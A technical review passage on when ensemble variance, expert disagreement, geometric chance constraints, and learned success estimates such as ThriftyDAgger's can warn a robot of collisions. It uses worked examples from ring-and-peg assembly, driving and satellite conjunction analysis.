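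An ensemble's variance usually describes velocities, and the same spread of velocities can lead to very different position errors. As an illustration, suppose the variance reflects the real error, and the policy's sideways velocity error has a standard deviation of 2 mm per second. If the error is constant, the position error after one second has a standard deviation of 2 mm. If it instead changes at random at each of 20 steps during that second, most of it cancels out and the standard deviation is only 0.45 mm. With 2 mm of clearance, the probability of contact is 32% in the constant case and well under 1 in 10,000 in the random case.

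The networks can also share an error. If they all steer the ring towards a point 3 mm left of centre, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 mm between them, contact is practically certain. Yet the variance is 0.04 mm², far below even the strictest limit in the table.

Motion planners have long compared position errors with clearance. *LQG-MP* (Berg, Abbeel and Goldberg, 2010) predicts how widely a robot's position will vary along a path, given its sensors and controller, and uses this to compute the probability of avoiding a collision. *Exact and Bounded Collision Probability for Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainty* (2021) also assumes normally distributed errors, and it treats the shapes of the robot and the obstacles as known. A policy learned from demonstrations comes with no such description of its surroundings.

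### The same gap in expert disagreement

Suppose now that the expert's action would keep the ring centred, and that the policy's sideways velocity differs from the expert's by $\delta$. If nobody corrects this for a time $t$, the ring drifts by $\delta t$. It stays clear of the sides as long as $\delta t<c$, so the squared disagreement has to satisfy

$$D=\delta^2<\left(\frac{c}{t}\right)^2$$

If a correction takes half a second, a policy with 2 mm of clearance can differ from the expert's velocity by up to 4 mm per second, which is a squared disagreement of 16. With 20 mm of clearance, the limit is 40 mm per second and the squared disagreement is 1,600, again 100 times as large.

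Menda and colleagues criticise SafeDAgger's single threshold for this reason, arguing that any one value is either too strict far from danger or too lax near it. In ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues extend the objection to both indicators. They point out that the robot can't tell from a state's familiarity how precisely it has to act there. Disagreement is a flawed measure of risk even when the robot predicts it accurately, because a large difference from the expert's action may be harmless while a gripper moves through free space but unacceptable while it is grasping an object.

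*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) shows how training a policy to reduce disagreement can favor dangerous behavior, using the example of a car learning to drive along the edge of a cliff. Methods like DAgger treat every departure from the expert's action as equally bad. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert holds the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately could therefore have a lower average disagreement than one that stays on the road and makes small steering errors. The paper proposes accounting for how much harm each error is likely to do over the rest of the run.

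### Bottleneck states

Menda and colleagues' case for variance depends on experts keeping their distance from failure, which they can't do in some tasks. In the ring task, every successful demonstration passes through the same bottleneck, where the ring is around the peg and almost touching it.

The demonstrations also converge beside an obstacle. In the real ring task, Oh and Matsubara began with five demonstrations from starting positions that varied by up to 20 mm in each direction. If the five paths are spread across the full 40 mm, neighbouring paths are on average 10 mm apart. If the ring has 2 mm of clearance on each side of the peg, the same paths must fit into a band 4 mm wide, so neighbouring paths are at most 1 mm apart on average. The training data is therefore densest where the ring is closest to contact, and the ensemble's variance is likely to be lowest there. Oh and Matsubara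 report that in their robot tests, the variance gate called for help in places such as the varied starting area, but left the policy in control in narrow places even when a collision was imminent.

The gate that Menda and colleagues originally considered could make this problem worse. It would allow more disagreement when the variance was lower, and they experimented with a limit inversely proportional to the variance. Suppose this limit is 9 when the variance is 1. Just above a well-demonstrated peg, where the variance might be 0.1, the limit would rise to 90. The gate would then accept a sideways velocity error of about 9.5 mm per second (the square root of 90), which would use up 2 mm of clearance in about a fifth of a second.

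Menda and colleagues acknowledge that a gate using only variance allows arbitrarily large departures from the expert in sufficiently familiar states, which can lead to unsafe states. Adding a fixed limit on disagreement prevents the largest departures, but a limit strict enough for the peg would cause constant false alarms over the open table. In their conclusion, they call the underlying problem a "conflation of safety and familiarity" and leave it to future work, giving bottleneck states as the example.

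Traffic can produce a similar failure without a narrow gap. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* describes a simulated drive in which the car ahead suddenly turned right while a partly trained policy was driving. The human supervisor judged that the policy needed help, but the ensemble's variance stayed below its threshold. With a better-trained policy, the variance triggered an alarm on a bend that the supervisor thought the policy could handle. These are only two selected moments, but they show that the variance can both miss a need for help and raise a false alarm.

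### When more demonstrations help

Extra demonstrations at the peg lower the variance, but the gap stays the same width. Whether the robot becomes safer depends on what causes its errors. Suppose that part of the error comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The rest comes from other causes, such as imprecise motors or noisy sensors, and doesn't shrink. If the two parts are independent, the total variance is

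$$s^2=\frac{v}{n}+w$$

where $n$ is the amount of data relative to the starting amount, $v$ is the variance due to lack of data at the start, and $w$ is the variance from everything else. At best, an ensemble measures $v/n$. It can't measure motor errors, for instance, because these occur after the networks have chosen an action.

With $v$ = 4 mm² and a clearance of 2 mm, the probabilities of contact are:

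| Amount of data | Variance measured by the ensemble | Probability of contact if $w$ = 1 mm² | Probability of contact if $w$ = 0.1 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 4 mm² | 37% | 32% |
| 10 times as much | 0.4 mm² | 9% | 0.5% |
| 100 times as much | 0.04 mm² | 5% | practically zero |

With ten times the data, the ensemble's variance is 0.4 mm², so a gate with a limit of 0.6 mm² no longer triggers requests for help. That is the right decision if $w$ is 0.1 mm². If $w$ is 1 mm², the policy still has a 9% chance of contact, and more data cannot reduce it below 4.6%.

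More demonstrations solve the problem when lack of data causes nearly all of the error. This seems to have been true in Heo and colleagues' shelf experiment, where a few well-timed corrections nearly eliminated collisions. Oh and Matsubara's method also relies on this condition. It multiplies the ensemble's variance by an estimate of the required precision, so the robot needs more demonstrations in narrow places before it stops requesting help. If motor or sensor errors are large compared with the gap, the robot could stop requesting help too soon.

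### Where the indicators do track collisions

The best evidence that variance indicates collision risk comes from driving. In Kelly and colleagues' simulation, variance tracked collisions, probably because the policy observed its distance to parked cars and human drivers seldom get close to them.

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested ensembles on networks that used camera images to keep a simulated car in its lane. Their data contained more than 250 failures from over 70 simulations. Some failures came from conditions absent from the training data, such as snow or darkness, and others from faults deliberately added to the networks. They set the alarm threshold using the ensembles' variance during ordinary driving. The ensembles detected most of the failures, often several seconds ahead,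 with no false alarms.

This is an impressive result, but the task suits variance well, because the unfamiliar look of a snowy road is also what makes the network steer badly. When an assembly robot reaches a familiar peg 3 mm off course, variance can be low despite the error because the peg still looks familiar.

Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, obtained more mixed results in the same simulator. They estimated uncertainty by running a network 128 times with dropout. They then labelled 200 images by hand, marking the steering as unsafe if a straight path at the chosen angle would leave the road within about three seconds. For a network that output the angle as a single number, variance identified unsafe steering with an AUROC of only 0.64.

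A second network gave a probability for each of 200 narrow ranges of angle. Michelmore and colleagues used these probabilities to compute *mutual information*, which is high when the individual runs are each confident but favour different angles. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.77. In complete drives, it detected 73% of crashes three seconds ahead, but it also flagged 28% of moments that did not lead to a crash. These results show a connection with crashes, but an emergency brake that acted on mutual information would often stop the car for no reason.

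Disagreement with the expert can also indicate nearby obstacles. The adaptive mechanism in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning* trains a network to recognise actions that differ from the expert's by more than a threshold, and to anticipate such differences in later steps. On a simulated straight road with traffic cones and a roadblock, it triggered requests for help only near the obstacles, while ThriftyDAgger triggered them along the whole row. In a larger test with heavy traffic, each method could use up to 2,000 steps of expert control. The policy trained with the adaptive mechanism completed 82% of its test drives, compared with 60% for EnsembleDAgger and 84% for the expert, a trained network standing in for a person.

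Disagreement works well for cones because avoiding one takes a definite turn of the wheel, so a policy that hasn't learned to turn differs greatly from the expert exactly where the danger is. But during the ring's final descent, the expert makes only small corrections, so even a small difference from the expert can be dangerous. The adaptive mechanism would have trouble detecting such differences because it labels actions using a threshold, the policy's average squared difference from the expert, which doesn't change with the clearance.

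Variance is therefore a reasonable collision alarm if experts stay well clear of obstacles, the policy's inputs show where those obstacles are, and lack of data causes most of the policy's errors. Disagreement works best if the expert acts very differently near an obstacle than an untrained policy would. A fixed threshold on either indicator also requires the clearance to be similar throughout the task. Driving on an open road often comes close to meeting these conditions, while assembly often fails to meet several of them at once.

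### Whether either indicator can detect collision risk

Oh and Matsubara make the stronger claim that neither indicator can detect collision risks, because the robot still lacks information about how much precision its environment requires.

The claim is correct for their ring policy in one important case. Imagine two workbenches that differ only in the position of the second peg, which leaves the ring 2 mm of clearance on one bench and 20 mm on the other. The policy has no input for that peg, so until something touches, it receives the same twelve numbers on both benches. Every network in the ensemble then proposes the same action on both, and the variance is identical. So is any disagreement that a second network predicts from those inputs. With a position error of 2 mm, the probability of contact is 32% on one bench and practically zero on the other. Better training or a better threshold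 can't separate the two cases, because the necessary information isn't in the inputs. (A robot whose inputs give the wrong position for the peg has a related problem.)

Measured disagreement is an exception, because the expert can see the second peg. If the expert slows from 20 to 5 mm per second on the narrow bench while the policy continues at 20, the squared disagreement is 225. On the wide bench, where both move at 20, it is zero. But measuring disagreement requires an expert to give an action at every step, and a person doing that could control the robot instead of the policy.

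Adding the clearance to the policy's inputs would solve only part of the problem. If the demonstrations used a 4 mm gap and the robot now measures a 2 mm gap, the variance may well rise because the input is unfamiliar. But the variance can stay low if the demonstrations also used a 2 mm gap, even though the gap is just as small. So the clearance has to affect the alarm's threshold as well as the policy's action.

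Measuring clearance directly can predict collisions better than scores from the policy's outputs. *Successful but Unsafe* tested whether various signals could predict a collision within the next three movements of a robot navigating a building. In places where the robot had not already got stuck, scores from the policy's outputs had AUROCs of 0.478 to 0.645, while clearance computed from depth images had AUROCs of 0.714 to 0.851.

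The researchers then used the depth images to block forward steps that would leave less than 5 cm of clearance, and turned the robot towards open space instead. For one policy, the share of routes completed without any contact rose from 29.1% to 39.2%. It reached 61.3% when the simulator's exact map replaced the depth images. The policy didn't change, so the improvement came from using information about the surroundings. The study's scores were quantities such as the entropy over possible moves, not ensemble variance. The researchers note that a policy's internal features might contain information about risk that its outputs don't show.

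Oh and Matsubara's claim is too strong as a general statement, though. Kelly and colleagues' result contradicts it, and so does one of Oh and Matsubara's own. In their simulation with narrow gaps, where touching a wall counted as failure, 73% of training runs succeeded with a variance gate, compared with 52% when the expert took over at random. Hoque and colleagues also tested a version of ThriftyDAgger that used only variance to decide when to request help. On a simulated ring-and-peg task, its policy succeeded in 49 of 100 runs by itself and in 18 of 20 when it could request help from a person. Help at random moments would probably have raised success too, and runs were counted as successes regardless of contact, but variance was clearly of some use even in a task with bottlenecks.

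Variance is most useful against collisions that begin when the robot drifts into unfamiliar states. It will probably trigger an alarm in time if a ring strays several centimetres on its way to the peg, but probably not if the ring arrives by the usual route 3 mm off centre. The ensemble in Huang and colleagues' tests missed nearly all misalignments of this second kind.

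## When the robot's map or position estimate is wrong

An engineer can find that a policy has no input for clearance and add one, but a wrong measurement is harder to notice. Suppose the robot has the correct clearance for the ring, 2 mm on each side, but its environment model places the peg 3 mm to the right of its true position. The policy centres the ring over the wrong point, and the ring will hit the peg even though all the data available to the robot are consistent with a good descent.

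### Where a 3 mm error comes from

Small errors in angle can shift an object's estimated position by several millimeters. When a robot arm uses a camera, software converts positions in the image into the arm's coordinates. A calibration error of 0.17 degrees in the camera's angle makes a peg 1 m away appear 3 mm out of place. On a mobile robot, a heading error of half a degree shifts the estimated position of a peg 80 cm ahead by 7 mm.

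Objects also move. Someone may nudge the fixture after the last camera image, or the gripper may block the camera's view during the descent while the software keeps using the old position. The part can also slip in the gripper. In Oh and Matsubara's ring task, none of the policy's twelve inputs would change if the ring slid 3 mm in the gripper.

An error matters to an imitation policy mostly if it has changed since the demonstrations. If the camera was 3 mm off when the expert demonstrated the task and is still off by the same amount, the errors cancel, because the policy has learned to bring the ring to the reading at which the demonstrations succeeded. Knocking the camera after the demonstrations is dangerous because the errors may no longer cancel.

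### Why the ensemble agrees

Every network in the ensemble receives the same wrong reading, and the variance measures only how much their outputs differ, not whether those outputs suit the actual scene. If the reading lies well inside the range that the demonstrations covered, the outputs are similar and the variance is low. The same limitation appears in Kelly and colleagues' notation, where the human expert acts on the full state of the world but the policy's action and doubt depend only on an observation.

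The formula for contact in a channel needs one more term when the errors centre on an offset $b$ instead of zero. With clearance $c$ and a spread of $s$,

$$P(\text{contact})=1-\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-b}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-c-b}{s}\right)\right]$$

For $c$ = 2 mm, $b$ = 3 mm and $s$ = 0.3 mm, the probability of contact is 99.96%. The variance is only 0.09 mm², well below the 0.6 mm² limit that kept the risk at 1% for this clearance without an offset. A robot that used the correct clearance and spread but left out the offset ($b$ = 0) would calculate a risk of about 1 in 40 billion.

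More demonstrations don't help, because they reduce $s$ but don't change $b$. If the offset varies between sessions, the expert's corrections for the same reading point in different directions, and the networks all learn the average correction.

Variance can still reveal a wrong reading if the reading is unusual, such as a peg position outside the demonstrated area. Kelly and colleagues' road test provides little evidence about wrong readings because the policy's inputs were probably close to exact. Their car had laser scanning and high-fidelity localisation, and the parked cars existed only in software.

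### What an expert would do differently

A person standing at the bench may see that the ring is too far to the right. If they would steer it left at 6 mm per second while the policy moves straight down, the squared disagreement is 36, and the alarm detects an error that did not show up in the variance.

Disagreement with the expert can reveal a wrong position estimate only if the expert has better information than the policy. An expert program that reads the same wrong peg position would also move straight down, so the disagreement would be zero. In simulation, the expert program often reads the true state, so simulated tests can overstate how well disagreement will work as an alarm on a real robot whose modelled expert shares its sensors.

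Predicted disagreement has a similar problem, because the network that predicts it also receives the wrong reading and at best learns an average. Suppose half of the training descents had the 3 mm offset and a disagreement of 36, and the other half had no offset and a disagreement of zero. If the inputs look the same with and without the offset, a network trained on squared error predicts 18 every time. That prediction might justify calling a person for every descent, but it can't identify which descents have the offset. If the offset appeared only after training, the prediction stays near zero.

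Even a live expert can miss a three-millimetre error, because it is hard to see from across a room. If the supervisor's screen draws the peg where the environment model puts it, the ring looks centred despite the error.

### What position error does to a tight insertion

Brown, Hollinger and Lee (2026) directly measured the effect of position error in *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*. A robot arm had to put a fragile peg into a hole 8 mm across, with about 0.5 mm of clearance. The policies received an estimate of the hole's position and readings of the force on the arm. In simulation, the researchers added uniform noise to the hole's position, from ±1 mm up to ±7.5 mm. They also ran more than 1,600 insertions on a real arm.

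Some policies commanded only the peg's position. Others could choose, for each direction, whether to command a position or a force. With the noise used in training, which had a standard deviation of 1 mm, the position-only policies succeeded in 95% of simulated attempts. With noise of up to 7.5 mm, the policies that could control force succeeded in only about 40%, and the rate for position-only policies was about 10 percentage points lower. On the real arm at that noise level, the best force-controlling policy developed in the study succeeded in 68% of attempts, compared with 33% for position control.

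The rate of broken pegs, however, stayed roughly constant in simulation as the noise grew. The real arm broke one peg. Position error made the robot fail more often but not break pegs more often, probably because the arm yielded on contact and the policies searched for the hole by touch. In simulation, the policies that could choose force control pressed the peg steadily against the surface and slid it around until it reached the hole.

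This result is less reassuring for a collision alarm than it sounds, because most successes at the highest noise level probably began with the peg landing in the wrong place. If the noise is independent in the two horizontal directions and the peg has 0.5 mm to spare on every side, a peg lowered straight at the estimated position would enter cleanly about 20% of the time with 1 mm of noise and 0.3% of the time with 7.5 mm. Landing in the wrong place is acceptable when contact is part of the plan, but it would count as a collision in a task where the robot mustn't touch the surface. The policies also learned by trial and error rather than from demonstrations, so a cloned policy that had never practised searching might do much worse.

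### Computing collision probability from geometry

The most direct way to account for a possible position error is to estimate its size and include it in the risk. Suppose repeated checks show that the calibration error has a standard deviation of 1.5 mm. Adding its variance to the ensemble's 0.09 mm² gives a total of 2.34 mm², of which the ensemble measured only 4%. The combined standard deviation is 1.53 mm, so with 2 mm of clearance, the probability of contact is 19%.

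Du Toit and Burdick (2011), in *Probabilistic Collision Checking with Chance Constraints*, work this out for a robot and an obstacle whose positions are both uncertain. A *chance constraint* is a rule that the probability of collision must not exceed a chosen limit $\delta$. For a small round robot and normally distributed errors, they approximate the probability as

$$P(C)\approx\frac{V}{\sqrt{\det(2\pi\Sigma)}}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\,d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d\right)$$

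Here $d$ is the estimated displacement between the robot and the obstacle, and $V$ is the volume the robot occupies, or its area if it moves in a plane. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes the uncertainty in the displacement. If the errors in the robot's and obstacle's positions are independent, $\Sigma$ is the sum of their covariance matrices.

If the errors are correlated, the shared part must be subtracted from that sum. Du Toit and Burdick include this correlation for obstacles that react to the robot, but it also matters for calibration. When one camera measures both the ring and the peg, a calibration error that shifts both by 3 mm leaves the displacement between them correct. If the ring's position instead comes from the arm's joint angles, the camera shifts only the peg, and the displacement is wrong by 3 mm. Measuring both with the same camera can therefore remove an error that more training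 would not.

Instead of using the approximation, a planner can draw random positions for both objects and count how often they overlap. Du Toit and Burdick calculate that estimating a 1% probability to within about a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 samples, and 10,000 samples took their computer 4.6 milliseconds. That is fast for one position but slow for a planner that compares hundreds of paths. Chance-constrained planning therefore still relies on approximations. *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025), for example, turns the limit on collision probability into a simpler condition on the estimated positions.

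All of these calculations need a realistic estimate of the position error, and a detector's confidence is a poor substitute. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), the detector was most confident about people, who were also the closest objects, at 0.91 m on average. A safety margin that shrank as confidence rose would therefore have been smallest around people. The lowest confidence at each step explained 9.1% of the variation in risk, while the geometry of the obstacles explained 36.8%.

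*Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) states the general limitation that the guarantee applies to the estimated distribution of errors, not necessarily the true one. *U-OBCA* (2026) handles modest mistakes in the estimate with *distributionally robust* constraints, which must hold for every distribution within some distance of the estimated one. But a calibration error that shifts the whole distribution sideways by 3 mm moves it 3 mm by the method's distance measure, so the constraints don't protect against that error if the designer allows for less than 3 mm.

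### When more uncertainty gives a lower risk

The geometric calculation can also go wrong in the dangerous direction when the stated uncertainty is honest. Suppose a robot is driving towards an object that its sensors place dead ahead. The paths overlap if the sideways distance between their centres is less than 10 cm, which is half of the robot's width plus half of the object's. Compare this with a gap whose estimated centre is dead ahead and which leaves the robot 10 cm on each side:

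| Standard deviation of position error | Probability of hitting the object | Probability of hitting a side of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 95% | 5% |
| 10 cm | 68% | 32% |
| 20 cm | 38% | 62% |
| 50 cm | 16% | 84% |

As the sensors get worse, the computed risk of hitting the object falls from 95% to 16%, even though the best estimate still puts the object directly in the robot's path. The total probability must be 100%, so when the software spreads it over several metres, only a little falls within the 20 cm where the robot and the object would collide. This is called *probability dilution*, and engineers first noticed it when predicting close approaches between satellites.

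Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, trace the effect to the fact that the set of colliding positions is bounded. With walls on both sides, the safe positions are the bounded set, so worse sensors give a higher computed risk. The ring task contains both cases. The target peg has to stay within the ring's small opening, so more uncertainty raises the computed risk of touching it. The second peg is a single object beside the path, so enough uncertainty makes it seem to disappear. (Real walls have an outer edge, and the same thing would eventually happen to them.)

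If an object's estimated centre is 50 cm to the side of the robot's path, the computed collision probability rises from 0.003% at a position error of 10 cm to 9.7% at 50 cm, then falls to 3.9% at 200 cm. It never exceeds 9.7%, so an alarm set at 10% would never go off, however good or bad the sensors are.

Balch and colleagues don't dispute the arithmetic. A falling collision probability makes sense when the motion is random. If an arm really swings half a metre to either side, it will usually miss a narrow object. But if the object is standing still in front of the robot, a poor measurement of its position doesn't make a collision less likely.

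Low thresholds offer only partial protection. A NASA group treated satellite encounters as high risk when the computed collision probability exceeded 0.044%. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold would flag 91% of impending head-on collisions when the position uncertainty was ten times the satellites' combined radius, 65% at twenty times, and none beyond about 34 times. Robots are rarely that uncertain about their surroundings, but they also tend to use higher thresholds. With a threshold of 1%, the same formula gives no alarms once the uncertainty exceeds about seven times the combined radius, which is 70 cm for a combined radius of 10 cm.

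In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) simulated a small wheeled robot travelling 36 m along a corridor full of pedestrians, and their results look like dilution. When they overstated only the uncertainty in the pedestrians' movements, the robot became slow and cautious, and in the densest crowd it reached its goal in 95.41% of runs. When they also overstated the uncertainty in the robot's own position, it sped up from 0.72 to 0.80 m per second and its success rate fell to 67.33%. The average predicted risk fell from 1.59% to 0.76% per step, while the share of steps in which the robot was too close to someone rose from 4.1% to 4.8%.

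Dilution explains the lower predicted risk and the higher speed well, but perhaps not the whole drop in success. The researchers inflated the position uncertainty by changing the noise settings of the localisation software, which can also change the position estimate. The effect was small in the sparsest crowd, where success stayed at 98% or more. Even the cautious setting underestimated by more than half how often the robot came too close.

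### Keeping clear of the whole uncertain region

The simplest remedy is to stop asking how probable a collision is and ask whether the measurements rule one out. The software draws a region around the estimated position that should contain the true one in, say, 99% of cases, and treats the whole region as occupied. *BLT* (2026) uses this rule for a round robot of radius $r$ whose position has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each direction:

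$$\text{required distance}=r+k\sigma$$

For 99% in a plane, $k$ is 3.03. Here is how it compares with the distance that Du Toit and Burdick's approximation requires for a 1% limit, with a combined radius of 10 cm:

| Standard deviation of position error | Distance required by the 1% probability limit | Distance required by the 99% region |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 45 cm | 71 cm |
| 40 cm | 60 cm | 131 cm |
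| 60 cm | 49 cm | 192 cm |
| 70 cm | 14 cm | 222 cm |
| 80 cm | none | 253 cm |

In the last row, the probability limit would let the robot drive straight at the object's estimated position. The region rule never allows that, but it soon requires more space than most rooms have.

Balch and colleagues recommend the same rule for satellites. If the errors are normal and unbiased, and operators move a satellite whenever two regions of four standard deviations overlap, collisions should occur in no more than 0.227% of encounters. This limit holds however likely a collision was before any measurement.

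Morris, Hejduk and Newman point out in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that the standard formula for collision probability assumes every possible miss distance and direction was equally likely beforehand. If that were true, the 16% in the example of the object dead ahead would be accurate on average over many such encounters. The assumption is poor for an assembly robot, because its task is to bring the ring to the peg.

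The stricter rule causes false alarms, and not everyone thinks the trade-off is worthwhile. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, accept that the collision probability can give a false sense of safety when positions are very uncertain. They still conclude that operators deciding whether to act should treat these diluted probabilities like any others. A satellite uses fuel to move, whereas a robot arm can often just pause, so the case for the stricter rule is stronger in robotics.

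*ColNav* (Sudha, Hatledal and Coates, 2026) tests the region rule with moving obstacles. For each obstacle, the software predicts a region that grows over the next three seconds, then checks whether the robot's planned path runs into that region at any moment. In a simulation with two vehicles crossing the robot's path, regions of three standard deviations reduced missed collisions to nearly zero, while a similar check with fixed-size regions missed 12.2%. All the methods had false-alarm rates of 5% to 7%.

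The best version, which also allows for errors in the prediction, reached the goal without a collision in all 20 trials when the other vehicles turned instead of driving straight as predicted. The best older method did so in 13 of 20. The best version had up to five times as many false alarms as the version that doesn't allow for prediction errors. With noisier sensors, it succeeded in 14 of 20 trials.

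Other remedies still compute a collision probability but stop it from falling to zero as the position error grows. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) replaces the circle of colliding positions around a robot with a half-plane that contains it, so a pedestrian anywhere on the robot's side of a line counts as a collision. This gives an upper bound on the collision probability, which doesn't fall to zero because the half-plane is unbounded. For an object estimated to be 50 cm away and a combined radius of 10 cm, the bound is 21% at a position error of 50 cm and 42% at 200 cm, and it approaches 50% as the error grows.

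Lee and Lee (2025), in *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution*, instead calculate how often one would measure a distance at least this large if the two objects were really just touching. For the same object, this frequency rises from 61% to 97%. A high value means only that the data can't rule out a collision, which is arguably what an alarm should respond to. Lee and Lee disagree with Balch and colleagues about the cause of dilution, but both approaches treat poor data as a reason for caution.

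In tight spaces, chance constraints can instead be too strict. Du Toit and Burdick explain that planners often divide the permitted risk among all the obstacles. If a 1% limit is split equally among 36 obstacles, each gets less than 0.03%, even those the robot will never approach. In *Online Mapping and Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2020), such constraints blocked narrow corridors through which the paper's own collision check could find a path.

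None of these remedies corrects an unrecognised bias. In the ring example, a region of three standard deviations based on the 0.3 mm spread extends only 0.9 mm to each side, well within the 2 mm of clearance, so the check passes and the ring hits the peg. Including the calibration error of 1.5 mm widens the region to 4.6 mm on each side, and the alarm goes off on every descent. To pass the check with this error included, its standard deviation would have to be no more than about 0.6 mm. Satellite operators with several days' warning often collect more tracking data before they decide whether to move. A robot arm can do something similar by pausing above the peg and measuring the ring and the peg again, preferably with one camera that can see both.

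## Learning which states lead to failure

A robot can learn which states need precision from the results of its own runs, without measuring any clearance. Suppose the ring policy performs the task 100 times. The ring jams in most runs where it is 3 mm off centre just above the peg, but the same offset 20 cm higher makes no difference. A second network, trained to predict how a run will end, will then predict failure for the low position and success for the high one. This network doesn't need the width of the gap (2 mm) as an input, because the results already reflect the precision required.

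### ThriftyDAgger's estimate of success

Hoque and colleagues built ThriftyDAgger around such a network, since neither familiarity nor disagreement indicates how precisely the robot has to act. For a state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$, the network estimates the discounted probability that the policy will reach the goal:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,\mathbb 1_G(s_{t'})\Big]$$

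The term $\mathbb 1_G$ is 1 in a goal state and 0 elsewhere. A run ends at the goal, so at most one term of the sum counts. The discount $\gamma$ makes later successes count for less, but only slightly. Hoque and colleagues set it to 0.9999, so a certain success 100 steps away is worth 0.99. Since their peg-insertion runs lasted at most 175 steps, $Q$ is close to the plain probability of success. The risk is one minus this estimate:

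$$\text{Risk}(s,a)=1-Q(s,a)$$

For each recorded step, training reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate and a target:

$$y_t=\mathbb 1_G(s_t)+\big(1-\mathbb 1_G(s_t)\big)\,\gamma\,Q\big(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1})\big)$$

The target is 1 at the goal. In every other state, it is the estimate for the next state multiplied by $\gamma$, which is slightly less than 1. High values therefore spread backwards from the goal, one step at a time. They never reach states where the ring is permanently jammed, because no recorded steps lead from there to the goal. States from which the policy sometimes jams the ring and sometimes threads it get values in between. The target uses the action the current policy would take next, so the estimate describes that policy even when a person performed the recorded step.

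This predicts task success, and collision is only one cause of failure. A ring that always scrapes the peg but still slides on has a risk near 0. Hoque and colleagues show a ring wedged against the side of the cylinder as one example of a high-risk state. A request for help at that point is useful for finishing the task but comes too late to prevent the contact.

### Thresholds from a budget of requests

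ThriftyDAgger's gate calls the person if a state is unfamiliar or risky:

$$\text{Novelty}(s)>\delta_h\quad\text{or}\quad\text{Risk}(s,\pi(s))>\beta_h$$

Novelty is the variance of the actions from five networks, averaged over the components of the action. It is used to detect states far from the training data, where the risk estimate can't be trusted. Risk is meant to detect bottlenecks that are familiar and therefore have low novelty. Control returns to the policy once its measured disagreement with the person is below a limit $\delta_r$ and the risk is below $\beta_r$, which is lower than $\beta_h$.

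The user chooses only the share of steps at which the robot may request help, such as 1%, and the software calculates these limits. It sets $\beta_h$ so that 1% of the states the policy has visited have a higher risk, which would be 50 states out of 5,000. It sets $\delta_h$ for novelty in the same way. For returning control, the limit on risk is the median risk, and the limit on disagreement is the mean disagreement in states where the person was in charge. In the peg-insertion test, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, so each triggered requests about as often as intended.

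A budget is convenient for the supervisor, but it makes the alarm depend on how a state's risk ranks against that of other states. If a poor policy is likely to jam the ring from 10% of its states, the risk condition covers only the riskiest tenth of those states. If the policy is nearly perfect, the riskiest 1% of states still exceed the threshold, even if their risk is only 0.02. A collision alarm would need a limit on the risk itself, and therefore accurate risk estimates. Hoque and colleagues' estimate only has to distinguish risky states from the rest.

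### Peg insertion, a small fleet and a cable

In the main simulated test, an arm had to pick up a ring and put it over a cylinder. Every interactive method began with 30 demonstrations and then trained for 10,000 steps, during which a person could take over. The human actions in the table include the demonstrations:

| Method | Successes without help, of 100 | Successes with help, of 20 | Human actions in the training data |
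|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | not tested | 4,004 |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 4,227 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 3,683 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 | 4,392 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 18 | 3,623 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 12 | 5,242 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 6,840 |

ThriftyDAgger trained a better policy than HG-DAgger, in which the person chose when to step in. However, ThriftyDAgger's policy also learned from nearly twice as many human actions as the version without the risk term. The two versions made about the same number of requests, 84 and 87, but each request lasted much longer with the risk term because the person kept control until the risk had fallen below its median. The person controlled about 42% of the training steps with the risk term and 9% without it.

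Extra data therefore probably explains some of the improvement from 49 to 73. The amount of data can't explain all of it, since the version without novelty had more human actions than HG-DAgger and did worse. In a second simulated task, stacking one block on another, the full method succeeded in 52 of 100 runs, compared with 31 without risk, 8 without novelty and 56 for HG-DAgger.

The fleet study gives better evidence that the requests were well timed. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the peg task. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a robot requested help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots the whole time. In sessions of 350 steps, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with both LazyDAgger and HG-DAgger, and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger also needed the fewest human actions in this study,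 179 on average. Its users found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 21 for LazyDAgger users.

In a test on a real surgical robot, policies used camera images to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. Without help, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger's in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Behavior cloning never succeeded. With help available, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger both succeeded in every trial.

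### Networks that predict collision

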